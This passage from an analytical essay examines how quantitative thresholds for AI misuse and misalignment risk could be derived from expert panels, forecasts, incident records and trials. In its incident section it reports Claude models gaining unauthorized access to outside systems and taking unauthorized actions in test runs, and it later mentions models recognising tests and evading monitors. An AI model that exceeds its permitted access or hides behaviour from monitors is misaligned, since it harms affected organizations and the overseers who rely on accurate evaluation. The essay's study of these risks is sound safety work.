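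The group with higher estimates reasoned that many criminals have little technical skill and would gain a lot from a model that could solve such problems. The group with lower estimates replied that real malware development involves many connected problems, so skill at isolated exercises makes little difference. Discussion brought the members of each group closer together but did not settle which group was right, so agreement on a panel may partly reflect who was on it. Murray and colleagues conclude that more exercises of the same kind would not help, and recommend measuring the steps of an attack more directly, for example with uplift trials.

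### Nine models of cyber attacks

SaferAI and its partners later built complete risk models. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) describes their method, which is meant to support statements such as "if a model scores above X, we are 90% confident that expected yearly damage exceeds $1 billion". *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applies it to nine kinds of attack, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by the most capable states.

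Human experts estimated the effect of AI for only one of the nine kinds of attack, ransomware attacks on small companies. The researchers approached 43 experts, and nine took part. Each had to make 50 estimates, covering ten factors at five levels of AI ability, with a range and a reason for every estimate. For the other eight kinds, the researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.5 play five invented experts, and one human expert checked its answers for implausible values.

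In seven of the nine models, the best AI systems of 2025 increased expected yearly losses, and none of the four main factors drove the increase in all seven. Expected losses fell in the models of espionage and of ransomware attacks on large companies. Claude's explanation was that the AI tools of the time could mislead or slow down skilled attackers, but Murray and colleagues attribute part of the fall to the narrow, symmetrical ranges it tended to give. The original estimates without AI included a small chance of very high values, and removing that chance lowers the average even if AI makes no difference to a typical attack.

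In the ransomware model that both humans and Claude estimated, Claude's probabilities were within 6% of the human ones on average. Its estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower. These differences multiplied, so the humans' estimate of the increase in total risk could be more than ten times Claude's.

The human experts also disagreed with one another, much more about quantities than about probabilities. One gave a value with AI that was only a third of the stated value without it, and another gave the same answer for every level of AI ability. An expert has reason to state a wider range when their estimate is far from everyone else's, but the correlation between that distance and the width of the range varied from 0.08 for one expert to 0.8 for another. Some of the ranges are therefore poor guides to how wrong the expert might be. The simulation accounts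 for some of the disagreement by drawing all the factors in each run from one expert, so that a consistently pessimistic or optimistic view carries through to the total.

The models leave out improvements in defence and assume that attackers can get around an AI developer's safeguards, both of which push the results too high. Other limitations push them too low, since the experts probably underestimated rare, extreme losses, and the method can't include kinds of attack that nobody has thought of. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers for decisions and consider comparisons between risks more useful. That is sensible within one model, but comparisons between the nine models are less reliable, because a panel of experts estimated only one of them and nobody knows whether Claude's errors are similar in the other eight.

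### Forecasts of epidemics

*Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2025) estimates the probability of the final harm directly, omitting most of the steps leading to it. The institute surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions. Respondents estimated the chance of a human-caused epidemic killing more than 100,000 people in 2028, and how that chance would change under various conditions.

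| Condition | Median expert's estimate for 2028 |
|---|---|
| None | 0.3% |
| AI matches a top team of virologists on a test of troubleshooting experiments | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same, with protected models and compulsory screening of orders for synthetic DNA and RNA | 0.4% |

A 0.3% yearly chance of an epidemic that kills exactly 100,000 people means 300 expected deaths a year, and a 1.5% chance means 1,500. These are minimums, because the epidemic could kill many more. In the influenza scenario, the median expert estimated that AI adds 0.95 percentage points to the risk without the safeguards and 0.1 with them, a reduction of about nine-tenths.

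The institute was soon able to check one of the panel's forecasts. Most participants expected AI to match the virologists only after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 model did so in April 2025, within months of the survey.

A second survey tested forecasts of the Active Site laboratory trial. Before the results were known, 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists predicted how many novices would complete the three core tasks.

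| Median forecast | With the internet only | With AI models as well |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% |
| Whole panel | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The superforecasters did best, though the differences between the groups could be due to chance. For a risk model, it matters more that the two panels made opposite mistakes. The first expected AI to take longer to pass a written test than it did, and the second overestimated how much AI would help in a laboratory. In a risk model that used both forecasts, these errors might cancel out and give a reasonable total without its builders being able to tell.

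The Forecasting Research Institute also asked the second panel how likely it was that a deliberate or accidental release would cause an outbreak in 2028 that kills at least 100,000 people or does $1 trillion in damage. The median estimate was again 0.3%. A quarter of the panel put it at 0.005% or less (at most once in 20,000 years), and another quarter at 1% or more (at least once a century). If a regulator set a limit of 0.1% a year, the median estimate would already exceed it, while a quarter of the panel would put the risk at least 20 times below it.

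Of the 65 people who answered again after learning the trial's results, 26 lowered their estimate, 30 kept it and 9 raised it. The median estimate fell to 0.2%. Among the 15 people who had predicted the trial best, the estimate fell from 0.18% to 0.10%. Before they learned the results, their estimates had differed only slightly from everyone else's, so skill at predicting laboratory work can't be used to identify who is right about epidemics.

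The panel's answers about hypothetical future trials resemble a dose-response curve. The median estimate of yearly outbreak risk was 0.3% if 5% of novices with AI succeeded at the core tasks, 0.7% if 25% did and 1.3% if 50% did, so each extra percentage point of success added roughly 0.02 percentage points to the risk. But before the real trial, the panel had expected 27% to succeed and put the risk at 0.3%, less than half the 0.7% it gave for a hypothetical 25%. The hypothetical results implied a larger benefit from AI than the panel had expected, which may explain some of the difference. People may also raise their estimates when asked to consider a worrying result, even one close to what they already expected.

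The two surveys give a similar reason to doubt the 1.5% figure. The first panel forecast a risk of about 1.5% if AI matched the virologists. AI had already done so when the second panel answered, but that panel's estimate was only a fifth as high. The panels had different members, so no individual was necessarily inconsistent, but a limit derived from the first panel's answer would have been far stricter than one derived from the second's.

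### A developer's estimate under outside review

AI developers also estimate risks themselves. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) divides its case on misalignment into eight claims and states their likelihood in words. For example, the company considers a hidden, severe tendency to pursue the wrong goals in nearly all situations "very unlikely", and considers safeguards "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe if such a tendency exists.

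Small differences in what such words mean can become large when someone multiplies the probabilities. If "very unlikely" means 5% and "somewhat likely" means 60%, the chance that the tendency exists and safeguards would fail is 2% (5% × 40%). If they mean 1% and 80%, it is 0.2% (1% × 20%).

SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026) reports that Anthropic raised its rating of the risk from models tampering with an organization's systems or decisions from "very low" in February to "low" in August because of recent cybersecurity incidents. It is good that the rating changed in response to evidence, but without a number, outsiders can't tell whether the estimated risk doubled or rose a hundredfold.

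Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed the argument on METR's behalf in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but they called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

They agreed mainly because the models' abilities were still limited, and gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. After seeing examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version, they thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. They were also not confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk if there had been one.

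That last criticism is the most damaging, because an assessment is informative only if its result would have been different had the risk been higher. If a company's method returns "low" 95% of the time when the risk is low and 80% of the time when the risk is high, a "low" result favours low risk by only about 1.2 to 1.

A model's limited ability is a reasonable but temporary ground for reassurance, and it is becoming harder to verify. In June, METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not establish an upper limit on the model's ability. It concluded, partly from trends and information from Anthropic, that the model probably could not fully automate research projects lasting several weeks. SiliconANGLE reported that by August, Anthropic's staff were heavily using a more capable unreleased model.

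Jurkovic and colleagues based their review only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither. METR had much wider access when it assessed the danger that AI would speed up AI research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low but found it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold, although Anthropic had concluded that they had not. In an earlier review, in May, METR (2026) had found that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its "very low" rating for the same danger.

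Despite the wider access, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to avoid helping competitors, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR adds that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. METR and Anthropic disagree about the threshold, and readers can't judge for themselves who is right.

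### What incident records can show

Radiation researchers could derive a risk per sievert because they had estimates of the doses atomic bomb survivors received and a comparison group. Records of AI incidents seldom include a measure of exposure or a comparison group, even when they describe the events in detail.

The most useful exceptions come from cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. Anthropic found three of the cases by searching about 141,000 transcripts in which it thought Claude could have reached the internet. That search missed some transcripts, including the one with the fourth case.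 Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts, had Claude examine the 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access, and found nothing else as serious.

Three cases in 141,000 transcripts is a rate of one in 47,000, while four in 481 million is one in 120 million. The second rate is about 2,500 times lower, mostly because the wider search covered many transcripts in which the model had no chance to break into anything. The rate that would matter for a limit is how often a model attacks a real system when it has the opportunity, which neither figure measures.

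Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorized actions affecting real people or organizations in 9 of 43 test runs by the UK AI Security Institute. That is 21%, with a 95% interval of roughly 11% to 35% if the runs were independent. The institute had given the model internet access and a hacking task, without cyber safeguards, so the rate is weak evidence of how often the model would do the same as an office assistant.

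Developers also report on customers who misuse their models. These reports can include only misuse that the company noticed on its own service and decided to publish, so they miss criminals who run a downloadable model on their own computers. If a company reports twice as many cases as the year before, misuse may have doubled, the number of customers may have doubled, or the company may have searched harder.

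Murray and colleagues cite an analysis that drew on more than 12,000 real cyber incidents involving AI. Such a collection can show which parts of an attack people want help with. Even with this many cases, researchers would also need to know about failed attacks and similar attacks without AI to estimate whether AI makes success more likely.

No record yet contains the harms that the developers' highest thresholds are meant to prevent, such as an AI-assisted attack that kills thousands of people, but this is weak evidence of safety. By the calculation behind the rule of three, three years without such an attack are compatible with a yearly chance as high as 63%, and ten years with a chance as high as 26%. Most people would put the chance far lower, but they would be relying on other evidence, such as the rarity of biological attacks before AI.

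Reporting rules could make the records much more useful. Aviation regulators could estimate one severe accident per million flight hours only because someone had recorded the hours. AI developers would have to report how many incidents occurred and how many times their models ran with each kind of access, such as to the internet or to company systems. They would have to report on a fixed schedule, even when they found nothing, and explain how they searched, because a company that searches more thoroughly may find more incidents and so appear more dangerous.

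The rules would also need a common scale of severity that includes near misses. METR (2026) has charted incidents by how far an agent knowingly exceeded its user's intent and how deceptive it was. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assessed the AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI used internally during the same month, with all four companies taking part. Repeating the assessment with the same definitions would show changes over time better than disclosures that each company makes when it chooses.

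Such records would still contain few or no catastrophes, but they could supply probabilities for the early steps of a risk model, such as how often an agent leaves its test environment or how often a monitor detects this. Experts would then have to guess fewer of the model's numbers.

### Discipline or false precision

Supporters of numerical estimates argue that a prediction can be proved wrong only if it is definite. Murray and colleagues point out that a predicted tenfold increase in damage can be checked against the following year's losses, while a predicted "significant" increase is hard to refute. Splitting a risk into steps also shows people exactly where they disagree, as it did when the two groups of experts differed about hacking exercises. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) argues for using forecasts of biological catastrophes from a tournament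 of 170 experts and superforecasters. It argues that these are probably the best estimates available, even though they may be wrong and the experts and superforecasters disagreed substantially.

The best argument against the numbers is that people can use them to lend authority to whatever decision they already prefer. When a quarter of a panel says 0.005% or less and another quarter says 1% or more, a company can find a respectable expert on either side of almost any limit. People also tend to quote the median without its range. A company that builds its own risk model chooses the scenarios, the experts and the assumptions, and outsiders may find a long calculation harder to challenge than a plain argument. METR found serious weaknesses in Anthropic's case without needing a probability from either side.

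The argument that numbers can be proved wrong is strong for the individual steps of a risk model but weak for its final result. The laboratory trial showed within months that the forecast of 27% was wrong. But if one expert puts the yearly chance of an epidemic at 0.3% and another at 1.5%, each year without an epidemic favours the lower estimate by a factor of only 1.012. It would take about 250 such years to favour it by 20 to 1.

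Forecasters could earn trust by predicting results that will soon be measured, such as the success rate in the next laboratory trial or the share of test runs in which a model exceeds its instructions. An estimate of total yearly risk is more useful for comparing options than for deciding whether a model is safe enough. If the median expert overestimated the epidemic risk tenfold in every scenario, the safeguards would still remove about nine-tenths of the risk that AI adds, but a model that seemed to exceed a limit of 1% a year would be well below it.

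## Deriving an AI threshold from dose-response data

Anthropic and OpenAI do not derive their capability thresholds from dose-response curves, but researchers already have rough versions of the risk models, volunteer trials and capability scores that doing so would require. The example below combines them, following the eight steps from evidence to a limit. All its numbers are invented except the rate of AI progress.

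### A worked example

A regulator wants to prevent AI-assisted attacks that kill thousands of people (step 1) and uses a model's score on a general capability index as the dose (step 2). It decides to tolerate an added risk of 1 in 10,000 a year (step 7). This decision has to come early because the researchers need to know how large an effect to look for.

Analysts estimate that someone attempts such an attack once every 20 years, or 0.05 times a year. An attack involves one step that volunteers can safely imitate and several that they can't. The analysts put the chance that all the other steps succeed at 2%. The added risk is then

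attempts per year × chance that the other steps succeed × rise in success at the tested step

Setting 0.05 × 0.02 × rise equal to the tolerated risk of 0.0001 gives an allowed rise of 0.1, or 10 percentage points.

Researchers give the tested step to five groups of 100 people (step 3). One group has only the internet, and each of the others also has one of four models. The last column shows the one-sided 95% upper bound on the rise.

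| Model's score | People who succeed | Rise (percentage points) | Upper bound on the rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| No model | 5% | – | – |
| 100 | 6% | 1 | 6.3 |
| 120 | 8% | 3 | 8.7 |
| 140 | 14% | 9 | 15.7 |
| 160 | 30% | 25 | 33.3 |

The upper bound is the measured rise plus 1.645 standard errors. For success rates p₀ without a model and p₁ with one, the standard error is

√(p₀(1 − p₀)/100 + p₁(1 − p₁)/100)

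For the model that scores 140, this is 4.1 percentage points, so the bound is 9 + 1.645 × 4.1, or 15.7.

For step 4, the analysts join the points with straight lines. The measured rise reaches 10 points at a score of about 141, while the upper bound reaches it at about 124. They choose 124 as the point of departure (step 5) because the data do not rule out an unacceptable rise at higher scores. Toxicologists start from the BMDL for the same reason. Fitting one curve to all the groups would use the data more efficiently and probably give a figure between 124 and 141.

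The regulator adds a margin of six months' progress (step 6). According to Epoch AI, the best scores on its index have risen by 14 points a year since September 2024. Six months' progress is therefore 7 points, so the margin lowers the threshold to 117.

In step 8, evaluators score each new model with the same tests, tools and computing budget. Each score is uncertain. On Epoch AI's index, for example, Claude Fable 5 scored 162.5 in June 2026, with a 90% interval of 159.3 to 165.8. With an interval that wide, a model that scores 114 could have a true score of 117, so a cautious regulator would act at 114.

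The 117 is not a proposal for a real limit, since GPT-4 already scored 126 on Epoch AI's index in 2023. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) criticizes one developer for setting thresholds at "material uplift" without defining how much uplift is material. This calculation defines it as an increase of 10 percentage points, which makes the success rate three times as high as without a model.

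*Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) recommends the ratio as the main measure of uplift because researchers can compare it across tasks. But they can't check a ratio alone against a tolerated risk. Under the example's other assumptions, a threefold rise from 0.1% to 0.3% would use up only a fiftieth of the tolerated risk.

### Sensitivity to the inputs

The least certain input is the number of attempts. The table shows the effect of changing only that number. The scores are best estimates, before any allowance for uncertainty or margin.

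| Attempts per year | Allowed rise (percentage points) | Score that reaches it | People needed in each group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 100 | None | – |
| 0.05 | 10 | 141 | 110 |
| 0.1 | 5 | 127 | 340 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 100 | 6,400 |

With a tenth as many attempts, no model could exceed the limit, because the success rate would have to rise by 100 points from 5%. With ten times as many attempts, the score falls by 41 points, or almost three years of progress. A tenfold error is quite plausible. When forecasters estimated the yearly risk of a human-caused outbreak, the highest quarter of answers were at least 200 times as high as the lowest quarter.

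The last column gives the size of trial needed for an 80% chance of detecting the allowed rise with a one-sided 5% test:

n = (1.645 + 0.842)² × [p₀(1 − p₀) + p₁(1 − p₁)] / (p₁ − p₀)²

Detecting a rise from 5% to 6% requires 6.18 × 0.1039 / 0.0001, or about 6,400 people in each group. Missing a dangerous model may be worse than raising a false alarm, so a regulator might want a 95% chance of detection, which would require about 11,200 people in each group.

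Groups of 100 would be too small to measure such a small rise. Even if a model gave no help and both groups had a 5% success rate, the upper bound on the rise would be 5.1 points. A regulator that required the bound to be below 1 point would have to reject that model even though it was harmless.

No one has run a laboratory trial with anywhere near two groups of 6,400 people. That would be about 84 times as many people as the 153 in the Active Site trial. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) lists a trial with 8 people and a pilot with two groups of five. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* treats the cost and duration of such trials as a hard limit on their role in continuing risk assessment. It suggests using large, rigorous studies to develop cheaper tests that researchers can repeat for each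 new model. That would spread the cost of a large trial over many models, as long as the cheaper test continued to predict the large trial's results.

Larger groups would not correct a biased comparison. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard, points out that search engines now include AI, so a group with "only the internet" may be getting AI help. Suppose this help raises the group's success rate from 5% to 8%. A measured 10-point rise then corresponds to 18% success instead of 15%, which moves the best estimate from 141 to 145. If the allowed rise is 1 point, the same error moves the best estimate from 100 to 123.

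The example also assumes that researchers can test models on both sides of the threshold. Suppose only the models scoring 100 and 120 exist. A straight line through their results reaches a 10-point rise at a score of 190. A curve on which the rise triples every 20 points fits the same two results but reaches a 10-point rise at 142. A toxicologist can find out which fit is better by giving another group of rats a higher dose, but AI researchers have to wait until someone builds a more capable model, which may already be above the threshold.

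### Why a capability score cannot be divided by ten

A toxicologist would divide the point of departure by 10 or 100 rather than subtract a fixed amount. Dividing most capability scores this way is meaningless because they have no true zero. A tenth of 5 milligrams is the same amount in milligrams or ounces, since zero means no chemical in either unit. The designers of a capability index choose where its zero goes, so what a tenth of a score represents depends on their choice. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* compares these indices to the Celsius scale, on which 2 degrees is not twice as hot as 1 degree.

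On its arbitrary scale, *Epoch AI* gives Claude 3.5 Sonnet 130 points and GPT-5 150. If it had chosen 30 and 50, every score would be 100 points lower, but the models would be just as capable. The example's 141 would become 41, and a tenth of that is 4.1, or 104.1 on the original scale. A tenth of 141 is 14.1, so the same safety factor gives two limits 90 points apart. The index in *FrontierCS 2* (2026), a set of computer science tasks, assigns zero to the model Kimi K2.7, so dividing that model's score by ten would still give zero.

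Time horizons are an exception because hours have a true zero. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) notes that, unlike Epoch AI's index, they connect ability to a quantity that has meaning outside the tests. When Epoch AI launched the index, 5 points corresponded roughly to a doubling of the time horizon. At that rate, dividing a time horizon by ten, or halving it about 3.3 times, would correspond to about 17 points, or 14 months of progress.

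Even then, regulators would have no particular reason to choose a factor of ten. Toxicologists use it to allow for differences in sensitivity between rats and people, or among people, and they have data on both kinds of difference. No one has measured how much more dangerous a model is when an attacker uses it than when a volunteer does.

Subtracting points is less demanding because it requires only that a point represent the same difference in ability everywhere on the scale. That also depends on an assumption, because the designers choose the shape of the curve that converts test results into ability. The danger added by each point can also vary along the scale. In the example, lowering a limit by 7 points reduces the estimated rise in success by 1.5 percentage points if the limit starts at 124, but by 5.6 percentage points if it starts at 150.

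Regulators can state a margin in points, time or risk, and each suits a different kind of error. A margin in points best suits errors in the score itself, such as the error of about 3 points on either side of Claude Fable 5's result.

A margin set as a length of time allows for delays between tests and improvements after them, but its size in points depends on how fast AI progresses. Anthropic's highest estimate in April 2026 was 67 points a year on its own index. At that rate, six months would equal 34 points, and the example's threshold would fall to 90. Progress also comes in jumps. Epoch AI's trend projects a best score of about 169 for early December 2026, but its 90% interval for a new leading model extends to 175. A single release that far above the trend would use up nearly all of a 7-point margin.

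Risk has a true zero, so a regulator can divide the tolerated risk by ten. This is the best place to allow for errors in the number of attempts or the success rate of the untested steps, because the calculation multiplies by both. But the allowed rise shrinks by the same factor and soon becomes too small for trials to measure. In the example, if the regulator used the upper bounds, even halving the tolerated risk would put the threshold below every model tested. A sensible regulator would still apply the main margin to the tolerated risk, because the largest errors are in those multipliers, and would add a smaller margin of time for delays.

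### Published proposals

The closest published proposal is *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, in which Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) try to derive common minimum thresholds for all developers. For cyber and biological attacks, they start from an equation much like the example's, in which expected harm is the number of attempts multiplied by the chance of success and the harm from each success.

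Their cyber threshold is based on a simulated 32-step attack on a company network. A model would need stronger safeguards once it completed the whole attack often enough for the lower confidence bound on its success rate to be above zero. Evaluators would fix the number of trials, the software around the model and a budget of 100 million tokens in advance. GPT-5.5 and Claude Mythos Preview, both released in April 2026, were the first models to complete the attack. GPT-5.5 succeeded in 2 of 10 attempts, and Mythos Preview in 3 of 10 in a first evaluation and 6 of 10 in a later one. OpenAI added safeguards to GPT-5.5 because of its own cyber threshold, whereas Anthropic's policy had no cyber threshold.

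With the specified method, the lower bound is above zero whenever a model succeeds even once, so the statistical condition requires only one success in the agreed number of trials. This rule is less cautious than a toxicologist's, because a model that succeeds 10% of the time has a 35% chance of failing all ten attempts.

Anterola and colleagues also estimate that public access to a model like Mythos Preview would add about $68 billion a year to cybercrime losses. If defenders used AI to cancel all the added harm from low-skilled attacks, $18 billion would remain. They compare these losses with the $1 billion that California and New York use to define a catastrophe, although those laws refer to a single incident and not a yearly total. Staying below $1 billion would require safeguards that cut exposure to about 1.5% of its level under public access.

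They stress that most of these inputs are their own assumptions. The threshold does not depend on those inputs. They set it at the point where models first complete the attack because that point is easy to observe and hard to dispute. This makes it a well-defined capability threshold, but they did not derive it from a tolerable level of harm. If their dollar estimate is even roughly right, a threshold based on harm would probably have to be lower.

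For biological weapons, they conclude that the data are too limited to set a threshold, but they describe how one would work. Experts would estimate how much a model raises the chance of success at each stage of an attack, and a computer would combine the estimates in simulations. A model would cross the threshold if it raised the overall chance of success by more than a set factor, such as 2, at the 90th percentile of the simulations. Most of the increase would also have to come from the hardest stages, for which no such estimates exist.

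They add this last condition because help with planning matters little if attackers still fail in the laboratory. They need it only because they limit the ratio, and doubling the chance of success at any stage doubles the overall chance, however small that chance is. A limit on absolute risk needs no separate condition, because the calculation already includes the difficulty of the other stages, as it includes the 2% in the example.

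Automated research has no specific route to harm that they could model, so they look for a speed limit that fits the wording of Anthropic's, Google DeepMind's and OpenAI's policies. They propose a limit of five times the normal rate of progress, sustained for at least three months. This produces as much extra progress as Anthropic's doubling does in a year, since (5 − 1) × 3 months equals (2 − 1) × 12 months. By their calculation, Mythos Preview represented progress at 2.7 times the earlier rate, well below the limit.

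This threshold comes from what companies have already accepted, with no evidence about what speed is safe. It can also miss a slower but longer acceleration. Progress at three times the normal rate for a year would produce two extra years of progress, twice as much as the limit is meant to catch, without crossing it.

Experts can also estimate the curve directly. Murray and colleagues suggest that their panel's answers about hacking exercises could be used to convert future models' scores into indicative probabilities. This takes a few days instead of months, but the panel's two groups gave final estimates that differed by more than 20 percentage points. In the worked example, an error of that size would determine whether even the most capable model was acceptable.

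### Objections to the comparison with older fields

An OECD account of discussions at the AI Action Summit tells readers to "beware the analogy" with nuclear power and aviation. The Frontier Model Forum's *Issue Brief on Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025) gives several reasons risk thresholds are harder to set for AI, including the lack of historical data and the possibility of unprecedented failures.

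Some of these difficulties also arise in older fields. Studies test volunteers in place of attackers, much as they test rats in place of people. Analysts have to guess the chance of success at steps they can't test, just as the Fraunhofer researchers estimated limits for the neck from other parts of the body. A 1-point rise can be too small to detect, like the extra cancers from a low dose of radiation. People in the older fields set limits anyway, using wide safety margins and stating their assumptions openly. The following objections go beyond these shared difficulties.

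**Attackers adapt.** They choose whichever method works best, whereas a chemical does not seek out the most sensitive person. Attackers may also try more often when an attack becomes easier. Suppose a model raises the success rate at the tested step from 5% to 15%, and this doubles the number of attempts. The added risk is 2.5 in 10,000, two and a half times the limit, even though the trial result is exactly what the regulator allowed.

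The best way to handle attackers' adaptation is to include it in the risk model. Analysts can let the number of attempts rise with the success rate and count alternative routes. If two independent routes each have a 10% chance of working, the chance that at least one works is 19%. In cyber security, where attacks are common, analysts could use real data to estimate how attackers respond. Nuclear regulators faced the same unsolved problem with sabotage, which they excluded from their safety goals because they could not measure it.

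**Models change after testing.** Users can give a model better tools, more computation or further training. In the network attack, raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved models' results by up to 59%, with no sign of levelling off.

A regulator can apply the limit to a model together with its tools and budget, and require new tests when any of these change. Robot standards already apply to the complete application rather than the arm alone. This approach fails once a developer lets people download a model, because anyone can then modify it and the developer can't withdraw it. The safety margin would have to cover every later improvement, which no one knows how to estimate. The older fields have no real equivalent of this problem.

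Two models with the same overall score may differ greatly in the skills an attacker needs. Epoch AI warns that a specialized model can score low overall despite being very capable in its own field. Even within cybersecurity, Anterola and colleagues note that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend at exploiting software flaws, but its lead at finding them was less clear. They therefore want separate limits for separate skills, much as the limits for robots differ between parts of the human body.

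Radiation protection offers another solution, since the sievert weights different kinds of radiation and different organs by harm. AI researchers could likewise weight tests by how well they predict success in trials with people, although this would need far more trial data than exist. Current indices instead weight tests by how well they distinguish between models.

Anterola and colleagues point out that, for biological attacks, analysts lack observations of all three quantities in their equation, so they can't check the model against events. Aviation and nuclear regulators also set limits on events too rare to count, but engineers can measure how often pumps fail, and radiation researchers can start from deaths at high doses.

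Researchers can still measure earlier steps, as in the example, and correct those parts of the calculation when they are wrong. The untested parts remain guesses, so the limit is only as reliable as the 0.05 and the 2%. Estimating radiation risk at low doses poses a similar but less serious problem, because scientists know what the harm is and how often it occurs at higher doses.

Human trials can't measure misaligned behaviour, because when the model itself might cause the harm, there are no volunteers to compare. A developer can run the model thousands of times, but this is like testing one person thousands of times, and the results are weak evidence of how the next model will behave. The model may also recognize the test and act differently.

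Developers can instead test whether a model can evade its monitors, since a model that can't has less opportunity to cause harm unnoticed. They can also count how often models break rules in real work, where there is no test for the model to recognize. Neither approach produces a limit by itself, and a sufficiently capable model could also hide its ability to evade monitors. The dose-response method is currently of little use for this danger.

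### Safety cases as an alternative

Some of these difficulties are reasons to replace fixed numbers with safety cases, which are arguments that a particular system is safe enough for a particular use. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) sketches one based on inability, in which the argument is that the system can't cause a catastrophe even if it tries. The safety case breaks this claim down by dangerous ability and gives evidence that the system lacks each one. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (2024) applies the same approach to cyber attacks.

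A safety case can use any relevant evidence, including evidence about safeguards and who will have access to the model. A fixed score applies equally to a model that only company staff can use and one that anyone can download. It may also become outdated when tests or attackers change, whereas the developer writes a new safety case for each release.

Anthropic has moved in this direction. According to Anterola and colleagues, the April 2026 version of its policy no longer named in advance which test results would show that a model had crossed a weapons threshold, and instead called for "a compelling argument". That month, Anthropic said that on a literal reading of its threshold for new weapons, "many models already" gave significant help, but that this reading did not match the risks it had in mind. Its difficulty with the wording supports judging each case on its merits, but also shows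 how easily a company can reinterpret a threshold that contains no number.

The main weakness of safety cases is the developer's freedom to choose the argument. The developer usually knows the test results before writing it and loses money if the conclusion is unfavourable. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, considers it critical that the EU's Code of Practice requires developers to define their risk tiers in advance, because this prevents them from adjusting their tolerance just before a release. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* proposes that a threshold should be specific enough for different evaluators with the same resources to reach the same decision. A threshold that only requires a compelling argument fails that test, and METR's disagreement with Anthropic over automated research shows that even a threshold that includes numbers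 can fail it.

A safety case also needs limits. Anyone making an inability argument has to state how much ability is too much, and anyone making an argument about safeguards has to state how often they may fail. Accepting either argument means implicitly accepting some number of attempts, chance of success and level of risk. If these aren't stated, critics can't tell which to dispute.

The two methods work better together. Reaching a set number requires a developer to make a case, which then determines what happens next. Anterola and colleagues, following Koessler and colleagues, intend their cyber threshold to prompt scrutiny, not to settle whether a company may release a model.

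In the worked example, a developer whose model scored 117 would have to stop and explain why releasing it was acceptable. The developer might argue that its customer identity checks keep out nine-tenths of would-be attackers. If so, only 0.005 attempts a year would involve the model, and the added risk would stay within the limit at any score. The decision would then depend on the nine-tenths figure, which auditors could test by trying to open accounts under false names.
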